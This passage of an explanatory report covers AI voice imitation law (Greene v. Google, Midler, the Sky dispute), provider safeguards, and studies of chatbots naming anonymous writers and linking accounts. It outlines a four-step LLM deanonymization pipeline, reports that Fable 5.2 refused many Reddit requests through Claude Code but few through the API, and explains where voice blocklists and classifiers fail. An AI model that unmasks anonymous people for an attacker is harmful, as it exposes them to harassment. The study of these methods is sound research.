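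The clones were also harder to tell apart from one another. A classifier trained on five sentences from each of 43 speakers identified the speaker of a new sentence 85% of the time when trained and tested on original recordings, and 53% of the time when trained and tested on clones. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The classifier never had to match a clone to an original recording, so the drop does not show that clones are harder to trace to the people they copy.

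## Sound-alike voices: Greene v. Google and product rules

David Greene, who hosted the US public radio programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. He says the male host sounds like him. A California jury may soon have to decide a question close to whether people recognise someone from manner alone, which researchers seldom test.

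### What Greene says Google took

In his *Complaint* (2026), Greene alleges that the host has the same "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms" as he does. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) that the similarities included the cadence, the intonation and the occasional "uhhs" and "likes" that he had tried for years to cut from his own speech. A former colleague had emailed him in 2024 to ask whether he had licensed his voice. Google's spokesperson said the host's voice is based on a professional actor whom Google hired and paid.

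Both accounts could be true, because an actor can sound like Greene without anyone having copied him. Greene argues that his mannerisms could appear in the podcasts only if his recordings had been in the training data, but that doesn't follow, and some of the mannerisms are not unique to him. One review he cites describes both hosts, male and female, as having the flow and cadence of a typical NPR explainer, including the filler words. The quoted passage doesn't mention Greene, though another review he cites, from the Poynter Institute, does.

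Listeners disagree too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the podcaster Mike Pesca, who used to work with Greene, recognised him at once. Several people online have named Greene, but others heard the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*.

Adam Eisgrau, who works on AI copyright policy for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told the same reporters that Greene may lose if jurors hear the tone and delivery of an archetypal anchor, learned by the model from many people. The Glasgow accent raised the same problem. A warm, conversational delivery hardly distinguishes one public radio host from another, but it may be enough to identify Greene to a listener who woke up to him every morning and knows few other hosts.

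### What the voice comparison measured

Greene hired a company that searches the internet for deepfakes to compare his recordings with the NotebookLM voice. It used four speaker verification models, which gave scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. Greene presents these scores as 53–60% confidence, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google trained its software on his voice. The company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

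A probability can't be negative, so these are not probabilities. They are almost certainly cosine similarities, the term that Greene uses for the company's control comparisons:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings of the two recordings. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A score of 0.6 means the embeddings are about 53 degrees apart and is not a 60% probability.

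The significance of a 0.6 score depends on how other pairs of recordings score. In Vevo's tests, real recordings averaged 0.76 against the same speaker and 0.09 against a different one, although the software and speakers were different from those in Greene's case. The company that tested the recordings for Greene also compared the AI host with four other male NPR hosts. The highest score was 0.35, for A Martínez, who scored 0.34 against Greene. The AI host is therefore closer to Greene than to any of the four, but four men are too few to show how unusual a score of 0.6 is. If one American man in 500 would score above 0.5 against the AI host, about 40 would do so among 20,000 male broadcasters, podcasters and voice actors.

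Greene was also not a random candidate. His friends and colleagues had already noticed the resemblance, so a high score was likely whichever side is right about the training. To find out where the voice came from, an expert would need the ratio

P(score if Google used Greene's recordings) / P(score if Google used a similar-sounding actor)

Nothing in the company's report suggests that this ratio is far from 1. Its chief executive nevertheless gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained the model on Greene. The scores support only the narrower claim that the two voices are alike in the features these models measure.

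Those features are mostly timbre, with some accent, so the comparison barely measures the cadence and mannerisms in Greene's allegations. It can't detect a habit of saying "like", which is a choice of words. A better test would play the AI host to people who know Greene's programmes, without saying what it is, and ask who is speaking. If they still named Greene when they heard the same delivery in a different timbre, they would be recognising him by his manner, without his voice.

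### The ruling on outputs and inputs

Google (2026) had the case moved to federal court in March. It argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which federal copyright law governs. Copyright law overrides a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts rights equivalent to a copyright owner's.

On July 23 Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), found that Google had not shown that the first condition was met and sent the case back to state court. He read Greene's claims as fundamentally about NotebookLM producing a voice that listeners take for Greene's, and treated any copying of recordings as only a means to that end. A voice cannot be copyrighted. A recording fixes one performance and cannot contain the whole of a person's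 voice.

Breyer contrasted this with two earlier cases in which the defendants had used the performances themselves. In *Laws v. Sony*, the singer objected to a sample of a recording, and in *Fleet v. CBS*, actors objected to the distribution of a film in which they appeared. Copyright law governed both. He added that copyright law would also override any part of Greene's unfair-competition claim that rested on copying alone.

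Greene therefore doesn't have to prove that Google trained on his voice to bring his claims. He had already alleged that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". By contrast, book narrators and other speakers have sued Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI systems, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

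The order settled only which court should hear the case. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. Greene's claims can go forward, but no court has yet decided whether the host sounds enough like him or whether Google meant it to.

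### Hired imitators: Midler and Waits

Breyer relied on *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1988 federal appeals court decision. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency did not copy the recording itself. The court held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. Google argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the mimicry, but Breyer answered that the decision concerned imitation in general.

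Four years later the same appeals court upheld a verdict for the singer Tom Waits in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*. Waits had refused to make commercials, and an advertising agency hired a musician to imitate his gravelly singing in a snack advertisement. The defendants objected that the trial judge had not told jurors that Waits had no rights in his style. The appeals court found that the instructions had limited the jury to considering his voice. The imitation had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, not just remind them of him. Waits's lawyer had agreed that the law does not protect style.

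That is close to a style-without-identity rule. In practice, the law allows someone to imitate a singer's style until listeners mistake the imitator for the original. But the "voice" in these cases can't mean only the timbre that comes from a person's anatomy, because both imitators had their own vocal tracts and could copy only what a singer can control, such as rasp, phrasing and attack. Researchers would call much of this style.

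*Midler* also creates a difficulty for Greene. His first claim rests on section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which forbids knowingly using another person's voice to advertise or sell without consent. The appeals court held that this statute did not cover Midler, because the voice in the commercial belonged to the imitator. She won under judge-made law, which Greene also invokes. If Google's account of the actor is right, Greene's statutory claim may fail for the same reason, unless he can show that Google used his recordings to train its voice.

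Intent matters too. In *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, the lawyer Vondran (2026) expects Google to argue that it did not knowingly use Greene's voice and that the shared features are common. He suggests that Greene look for evidence in design documents, the instructions to the actor, and any tests in which people said whom the voice resembled. Using an actor whose natural voice happens to sound like Greene's is different from telling an actor to sound like him, even if the recordings are identical.

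### The dispute over Sky

Evidence of intent was stronger in the dispute over Sky, a voice OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from September 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, speaking in this voice with a much livelier and more flirtatious delivery. It reminded many people of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day. Johansson said Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September, she had declined, and he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another professional actress, using her natural speaking voice, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson.

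National Public Radio then asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with those of Johansson and about 600 other actresses. Their software rated Johansson's voice more like Sky's than 98% of the others, but it often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's even closer. The researchers concluded that the voices of Sky and Johansson were similar but probably not identical.

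This comparison is more informative than the one in Greene's complaint because it had a large reference group. The result means about a dozen actresses in the group were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was, which fits OpenAI's account that someone else supplied the voice. It doesn't show whether OpenAI chose that actress for her resemblance to Johansson. No court has examined that question because the dispute never reached trial.

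The timing suggests that manner and context helped cause the public dispute. Some users had noticed the likeness in 2023, but the dispute began only when the same voice gained an expressive delivery and Altman referred to the film in a post. Because both changes happened at once, their effects can't be separated.

### How statutes define a protected voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". The definition covers simulations as well as a person's actual voice, whereas Midler's statutory claim failed because the statute she relied on covered only actual voices. The Tennessee definition doesn't mention timbre, accent or cadence, so a stock voice with someone's rhythm and turns of phrase could in principle count as that person's voice if people readily identified them from it. Unlike *Midler*,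 the Act doesn't require the person to be famous.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, is narrower. It would protect people against a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as their voice or visual likeness. Listeners would have to take the sound for the person's voice, so a voice that shared only the person's habits of speech would often not qualify. A stock voice with the grandfather's accent and pauses would probably be lawful under the bill, even if a cousin noticed the resemblance. If the cousin took it for a recording of him, the bill might apply.

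Judges in Japan have reached a similar test without a statute. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a voice actor who sued to remove more than 180 TikTok videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost in September 2026 because the videos were already gone. But the Tokyo District Court stated that using someone's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe that person's publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their identity.

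Each of these tests depends on whether people recognise the person, which depends on who is listening, and none lists the features that a developer may copy. Copying manner alone can therefore meet the tests in theory, but no decision described here has held anyone liable for it without a similar-sounding voice.

### How providers apply the rule

OpenAI set a clear style-without-identity rule for the speech models it announced in March 2025. Developers can tell the model how to speak, for example like a sympathetic customer-service agent, but only in preset artificial voices. OpenAI said it monitors the output to make sure it keeps matching the presets.

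Some providers also make new voices from recordings, subject to consent checks. OpenAI and Google both ask the speaker to record a set sentence agreeing to have a synthetic voice made, and OpenAI's instructions require the voice in that recording to match the voice in the sample. This stops a user from cloning a stranger's voice from a podcast, unless the user can also fake the consent sentence. But Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four relied on little more than a box in which users confirm that they have the right to clone the voice.

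ElevenLabs, one of the four, has a different safeguard, a list of "no-go" voices that it uses to try to detect and block clones of prominent people such as politicians and celebrities.

Output classifiers guard against a model drifting from its assigned voice. OpenAI described one in the GPT-4o system card, its safety report of August 2024. During testing, the model had once shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and stops the output if the voice no longer matches the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false.

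Suno, which generates songs from written requests, applies the rule to names. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Suno says it replaces an artist's name in a request with a description of a genre. A group of musicians led by Jason Isbell sued in August 2026, and Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights Of Publicity* (2026) reports that their claims do not depend on copyright. The musicians object to Suno using their names and replicating their styles.

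Suno argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech and that nobody can own a style (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The musicians have since extended their claims to Suno's newest model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. They say the model still imitates the artists users name. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in November, after 16 more acts, including The Chicks, had joined the suit (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The denial was procedural because the musicians had already replaced the complaint that the motion attacked, so Suno can try again.

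If the musicians are right about the new model, licensed training data and a filter on names are not enough to keep a person's identity out of the output. The dispute could also produce a clearer ruling on style than *Greene*, because Suno openly defends imitating it.

### What a check on speaker embeddings would miss

Several of these safeguards need software to decide whether two voices match, usually by comparing speaker embeddings. If Google's account of the actor is right, NotebookLM's host would probably have reached the public even with every safeguard described above.

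The host would pass the consent check, because the actor agreed and the actor's sample matches the actor's consent. It would also pass the output classifier, which compares the host with the approved preset, because the host is that preset. Neither check tests for resemblance to a third person. Sky would also pass both checks, if OpenAI's account of its casting is right.

A list of blocked voices does look for third parties, but only for those on the list, and longer lists cause more false alarms. Suppose that a provider blocks 1,000 voices and that the software wrongly matches an innocent user to any one of them once in 1,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance that a user matches at least one blocked voice is

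1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The provider would have to cut the error rate to about one in 100,000 to block only 1% of innocent users. That would mean requiring a higher similarity score before blocking a voice. A voice that is only similar, like the NotebookLM host, which scored 0.53 to 0.61 against Greene, might then get through.

Timbral embeddings also miss many of the cues in a speaker's manner, as the Orange and EURECOM tests showed. A generator could give a stock voice Greene's pauses and melody without raising its score much. Some of what people recognise is in the script. A language model that writes "like" and "uhh" where Greene would say them gives any voice some of his manner, and no embedding of timbre will register it.

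Providers could add an embedding trained to ignore timbre, but it would have trouble with Eisgrau's archetypal anchor. If it were sensitive enough to flag Greene's delivery, it might also flag many other public radio hosts. Asking listeners is slower but closer to the legal test. Before release, a provider could play a new preset to people who follow the relevant kind of programme and ask whether it reminds them of anyone. If many of them independently gave the same name, the provider could change the voice or ask that person for a licence. This would probably have identified Johansson, since the public named her unprompted. For NotebookLM's host, listeners might have named Greene, Laporte and Shepard, and Google would then have had to decide how many must name the same man before it changed the voice or sought a licence.

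## Writers identified from unpublished prose

Text has no vocal timbre, so anyone trying to identify the writer of an unsigned passage has only its subject matter and style as evidence. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a general-purpose chatbot could name her from a short passage she had never published. If the chatbot recognized her by style alone, a rule that lets a model copy style also lets it copy identity. It therefore matters how much the chatbot relied on the subject matter.

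### Three writers test themselves

Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic had recently released, 125 words of a draft column about a foreign political comedy and asked who had written them. Claude named her, although she had turned memory off and was using incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and so did Piper through the API, which lets programmers access the model directly.

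*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, acknowledges that a political column considerably narrows the list of possible writers before style is considered. It therefore also reports tests with other genres and other models.

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
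| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | not reported |

The fantasy novel is the best evidence that Claude identified Piper by her style, because nothing in its subject points to a journalist, but Claude needed about 500 words of it to do so. The progress report is about education, which Piper covers. The essay is 15 years old and describes competitive debating, which she thinks may have been a clue.

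One reader objected that Piper is known for giving models this test, so Claude may have been guessing the kind of person who asks. When Piper submitted a friend's messages from a chat channel, Claude did wrongly name Piper, but it also named another member of the same channel, which her reputation for the test wouldn't explain. Piper thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. In another reader's first attempts, Claude named the wrong writers, mostly from a list of favourites in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude answered "Kelsey Piper" every time.

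The columnist Megan McArdle looked for the shortest passage that Claude could identify. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she began almost 20 years ago, 1,132 of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had cut some biographical details. Some of both women's style seems to carry over into fiction, but Claude needed between four and twelve times as much fiction as non-fiction to identify them.

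In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens, a little-known blogger, repeated the experiment with his own writing. He submitted two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he thinks he had published at most three passing comments, and Claude reliably named him. His prompt also told Claude that other copies of the model had already identified him several times. That introduction alone never produced his name, so the jiu-jitsu text must have helped. The introduction could still have narrowed the candidates to people who run experiments on Claude and have enough writing online to be recognisable.

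### Misses and wrong names

Other people had less success. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, pasted a whole published post into Claude, accidentally including the blog's title, and Claude still couldn't name the author. Replying to Stevens's *Claude knows who you are* (2026) on LessWrong, one reader reported four hits and four misses. The hits seemed to come from the topics, and the passages Claude missed had the same cadence as the reader's public writing.

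When models misidentify a writer, they often name a better-known one. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, asked ten models who had written an unpublished post. Two answered correctly, and five named Scott Alexander. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi gave Claude one of his own texts 30 times. Claude named him 12 times, gave his surname with the wrong first name once, and named a more prominent Finnish writer on the same forum 17 times. Claude apparently inferred the author's nationality and community, then often chose the writer with more text in its training data.

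An idealised calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a passage fits a minor blogger's habits 20 times better than a famous columnist's, but before reading it, the model rates the columnist 100 times more likely to be the author. After reading it, the model still favours the columnist by five to one. If a longer passage fits the blogger 500 times better, the odds become five to one for the blogger. It therefore takes more text, or more distinctive text, to identify a little-known writer than a famous one.

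### Fifteen thousand private reviews

People who test themselves and publish the result are not a random sample, so their stories don't give an error rate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report an error rate in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search, a list of candidates or other writing samples.

The researchers' largest collection holds 15,136 unpublished peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did that part of the experiment himself. Nearly all the other texts in the table appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so that model cannot have been trained on them. The table shows the percentage of texts whose author each model named.

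| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Language-processing papers (any co-author) | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| Stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
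| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

The score for journal reviews is low partly because detection software classified about half of them as AI-written. For the Reddit comments, the model had to give the exact username.

An attacker who has a list of suspects can identify writers more accurately. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, and its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

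The error rate also depends on which answers the attacker accepts. Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of the recent public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of all answers. Someone trying to unmask a whole forum could ignore the low-confidence answers and make few mistakes, but most of the forum would stay anonymous.

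Mills's title is partly right, because recognition depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 4% of stories by authors without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. But a writer doesn't have to be famous to be identified. Among Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in one community over a year, the model correctly attributed 69% of comments, compared with 13% for users with 1 to 50. A model's rating of how well it knows a name also predicts the result. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the reviews by conference reviewers it rated as unknown, and 76% of reviews by those it rated most familiar.

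Results also vary by model version, and newer versions don't always identify writers better. In Piper's film test, a week before Claude Opus 4.7 named her, 4.6 had insisted that the author was someone else. Users then found that Opus 4.8 refused such requests far more often than 4.7 and failed to name some people whom 4.7 had named from similar prompts. Refusals depend on more than the model. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but only 14 of the same comments went unanswered through the API. A refusal in one program therefore doesn't show that the model can't identify the writer.

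### How much of the clue is the subject

Desai and colleagues also tested how well a model can identify authors from a paper's subject alone, using 34 recent papers that detection software had judged to be human-written. Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 12% of the papers when given five keywords and asked who works on the topic. It named one for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text. Much of its success on papers therefore came from knowing who works on what.

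Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28.4% of the time when given the review, but only 2% of the time when given just the title and abstract of the paper under review. Style can't explain all of this 26-point gap, because a review also reveals the reviewer's opinions, expertise and references. Fable 5.2 named 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. It identified another reviewer partly from a remark about being mainly a wellbeing researcher.

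A model's explanation of how it identified a writer doesn't show how much it relied on style. Piper found Claude's explanations mostly nonsense, even when it named her correctly. Most checkable facts in the explanations that Desai and colleagues examined were true, but the model may not have used those facts to reach its answer. The LessWrong post *Truesight* proposes better checks, such as shuffling a text's sentences, masking its names or paraphrasing it, to see which change stops the model from identifying the writer. Desai and colleagues tried only paraphrasing on this task. It lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit from 17% to 10%, so wording matters, but much of what identifies these users is what they talk about.

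### Linking accounts by facts

The facts in someone's posts can be enough without any help from style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an attack that finds a person's profile in a large collection. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as job, city and interests.
2. Another model computes an embedding of each summary, and software shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's.
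3. A stronger language model compares the shortlist with the target, picks the best match or rejects them all, and in two of the three tests a further model checks the pick.
4. The attack ranks its matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

It reports precision, the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker matches correctly. If an attacker makes 50 matches for 100 findable people and 45 are right, precision is 90% and recall is 45%. The table gives recall with the threshold set for 99% precision. The older method is adapted from an attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

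| Task | People to find | Candidates | Recall (%) | Recall, older method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit user in one film community to the same user in others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 33 | near 0 |

Most of the recall in the LinkedIn test came from reasoning over the shortlist. Embeddings alone reached 4.4%. The targets had publicly linked their own accounts before the researchers removed names and links, so they probably revealed more about themselves than someone trying to hide would.

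Lermen and colleagues also ran agents that search the web. The agents identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from summaries of the users' posts, at $1 to $4 a person, and 90% of the agents' answers were correct. The agents also appear to have identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

All three tests in the table assume that the target is somewhere in the pool, and an attacker usually can't know that. If π is the share of targets who are present, then

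precision = π·T / (π·T + π·W + (1 − π)·F)

where T is the share of present targets matched correctly, W the share of present targets matched to the wrong person, and F the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Suppose T is 40%, W is 2% and F is 1%. If everyone is in the pool, 95% of matches are correct. If only one target in a hundred is, the figure drops to 28%, and most of the people named are innocent. A stricter threshold restores precision at the cost of recall. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

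The paper describes the content of posts as the attack's main signal and leaves combining it with style to future work. The LinkedIn test compares biographies, and the film test compares opinions about films. At 90% precision, the attack matched 48% of people who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both places, but only 3% of those who had discussed one film in common. In the test on earlier and later comments, the matching model was given summaries that could mention how someone writes, but was not given the comments themselves. The experiments don't measure what style adds, though it can hardly add much. Even a tool that perfectly disguised a person's prose would do little to stop this attack if it kept the facts.

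### Training software to ignore the subject

An authorship embedding is the written counterpart of a speaker embedding. The training shows a network three texts at a time: a starting text A, another text P by the same author, and a text N by someone else. It then reduces the quantity

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a safety margin. If A is 0.6 from P and 0.5 from N, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.3. Training moves A closer to P and further from N until the loss is zero.

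With randomly chosen texts, the network could learn to recognise subjects instead of style. People return to the same subjects, so it could group a gardener's posts just by recognising gardening. Researchers therefore choose P on a different subject from A, and N on the same one. A study summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) used Reddit conversations as a stand-in for topic. *AuthorMix* (2026) used 50 groups of passages from out-of-copyright books, sorted by content. When its embedding compared passages by 50 authors who were not in the training data, a same-author pair scored higher than a different-author pair about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is real but far too weak to pick one author out of thousands from a single passage.

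Another approach hides the topic of the texts before comparing them. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) uses POSNoise for some of its tests. POSNoise replaces most meaningful words with grammatical labels and keeps punctuation and small words such as "but" and "of". "The tired dog slept, but not on the sofa" becomes "The ADJECTIVE NOUN VERB, but not on the NOUN". This removes most of the topic, but also any sign that a writer likes unusual adjectives.

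None of these methods completely separates style from content. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested a classifier meant to recognise researchers' styles in the abstracts of their papers, and it was right 53.2% of the time. It still scored 31.0% on abstracts that a language model had written on the same topics without copying anyone's style, so content alone could account for more than half of its success. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of 40,000 authors in four genres, represents each author as a mixture of styles, because people write differently in different settings. The model performed worse on Reddit communities missing from its training data, and the researchers acknowledge that it may still be using topic.

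Style embeddings matter most for little-known writers whom Claude can't name from memory. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, a 2026 comparison, found that open models were ineffective at attribution when given only authors' names, and that adding writing samples or style embeddings consistently helped. An employer with a folder of someone's old emails may therefore be able to identify that person's writing, even if they have no public profile and a chatbot couldn't name them.

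### Different genres and later years

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested how well software recognises writers when they change genre or get older. They collected stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan fiction site where the same people often write all three, and trained software to judge whether two texts had the same author. In same-author pairs, the stories came from different works, the reviews discussed different stories and the posts came from different threads. This only partly controls for topic, because the researchers kept topical words in the texts and did not match different-author pairs by subject, so a fan's favourite series could still help the software match their texts.

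They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the answer "same author". In half the pairs, both texts had the same author, so a program that always answered "same" would get 0.67. The best models, fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. The best score for a review paired with a forum post was 0.77, and other combinations of genres were harder. Training on a mixture of genres helped the most.

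Kiefer and colleagues also scored more than 4,000 individual features of style by

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres ÷ variation between authors)

A feature's score is positive when it varies more between authors than within each author's own writing, which is nearly the forensic phoneticians' criterion for a good identifying feature. Across all three genres, 80% of features had a positive score, but the average score was only 0.22. Between reviews and stories, the average was slightly negative. Most habits survive a change of genre to some extent, but few are reliable enough to identify a person on their own.

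Style also becomes a less reliable way to identify a writer as the time between texts grows. The F1 score fell from 0.90 for reviews written within a year of each other to 0.69 for reviews nine to ten years apart, barely better than always answering "same". If style drifts that quickly in general, it would be surprising for Claude and ChatGPT to recognise Piper's 15-year-old college essay by style alone, and her suspicion that the debating gave her away looks more plausible.

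## Rewriting text to hide its author, and imitating a named one

Writers who fear being recognized can have software rewrite their text before they post it. This is called authorship obfuscation, and like voice anonymization for speech, it aims to keep the message while hiding who wrote it. A style-without-identity rule also has to cover requests for new text in a particular author's style, which it permits as long as nobody mistakes the result for the author's own work.

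### Five ways to rewrite a sentence

The invented sentence "Frankly, the new timetable is a mess, and nobody asked us, did they?" has a writer who likes to open with "Frankly" and end on a question. The table gives invented examples of how five methods might rewrite it.

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Back-translation | Honestly, the new schedule is a disaster, and nobody asked us, right? |
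| Paraphrase | The new timetable is a mess and no one consulted us. |
| Persona rewriting | They've made a right hash of the timetable, and not a word to any of us beforehand. |
| Constrained decoding | The timetable became a mess after nobody asked for a new one. |
| Reinforcement learning | The new timetable is messy. They did not ask for our views. |

Back-translation translates the text into one or more other languages and then back into English. The vocabulary changes, but the opening word and the closing question can remain almost intact. A paraphrasing model rewords each sentence. In persona rewriting, a language model rewrites the text as an invented person, here a retired bus driver, would write it, which replaces the writer's habits with that person's.

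Constrained decoding forces a language model to include certain words. JAMDEC, a 2024 system, extracts keywords from the original, has a small model write many sentences that contain them, and then filters out the bad ones. The keywords preserve the original's subject but not always its point, as the example shows. KiP, also from 2024, trains a model with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when an attribution model fails to recognise the author, the meaning is preserved and the text is fluent.

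Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, compared samples from KiP and JAMDEC. KiP often stayed close to the original wording and sometimes broke words into fragments. JAMDEC moved further from the original wording but often lost the main point.

### Fifteen versions of one manifesto

Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, applied back-translation, paraphrase and persona rewriting, alone and in combination, to Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. Dilworth then tested the results with a standard stylometry package that compares how often texts use the 100 most common words. The package had eight texts to work from, and the three candidate authors were Hughes, John Gilmore and Timothy May. It attributed all seven rewritten versions to Hughes.

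The eight texts included the manifesto itself, so the software could match each rewrite to its own original. Someone trying to identify the author of an anonymous post would rarely have the original. Dilworth also published the distance from each rewrite to each of the eight texts, so leaving out the manifesto gives a rough correction. Even then, every rewrite is closest to another text by Hughes. The persona rewrite is only slightly closer to Hughes (1.310) than to May (1.316), while the back-translated version is much closer to Hughes (0.96 against 1.33). One text and three candidates are weak evidence, but they suggest that replacing a writer's habits hides the author better than back-translation does.

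Eight further versions contained invisible characters, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and British spellings. The software attributed all eight to May, but only because it could no longer match the words and May's texts happened to be the least distant. The distances from all three authors were about twice as large as before. Dilworth acknowledges that cleaning the text would undo this trick and that the hidden characters can make text harder to use with screen readers. The experiment did not include an attacker who cleaned the text or trained on rewritten examples.

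### Attackers who train on rewritten text

The semi-informed attacker on speech has an older equivalent for text. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) took 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers and rewrote them with DS-PAN, which simplifies sentences by fixed rules, and Mutant-X, which changes the text step by step until an attribution model no longer identifies the author. Their attribution software was right 76.7% of the time on untouched posts, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy (%) on rewritten posts.

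| Attacker trained on | DS-PAN | Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Output of both tools | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Output of the tool in use | 68.6 | 75.7 |

An attacker who knew which tool the blogger had used recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to DS-PAN and nearly all of that lost to Mutant-X.

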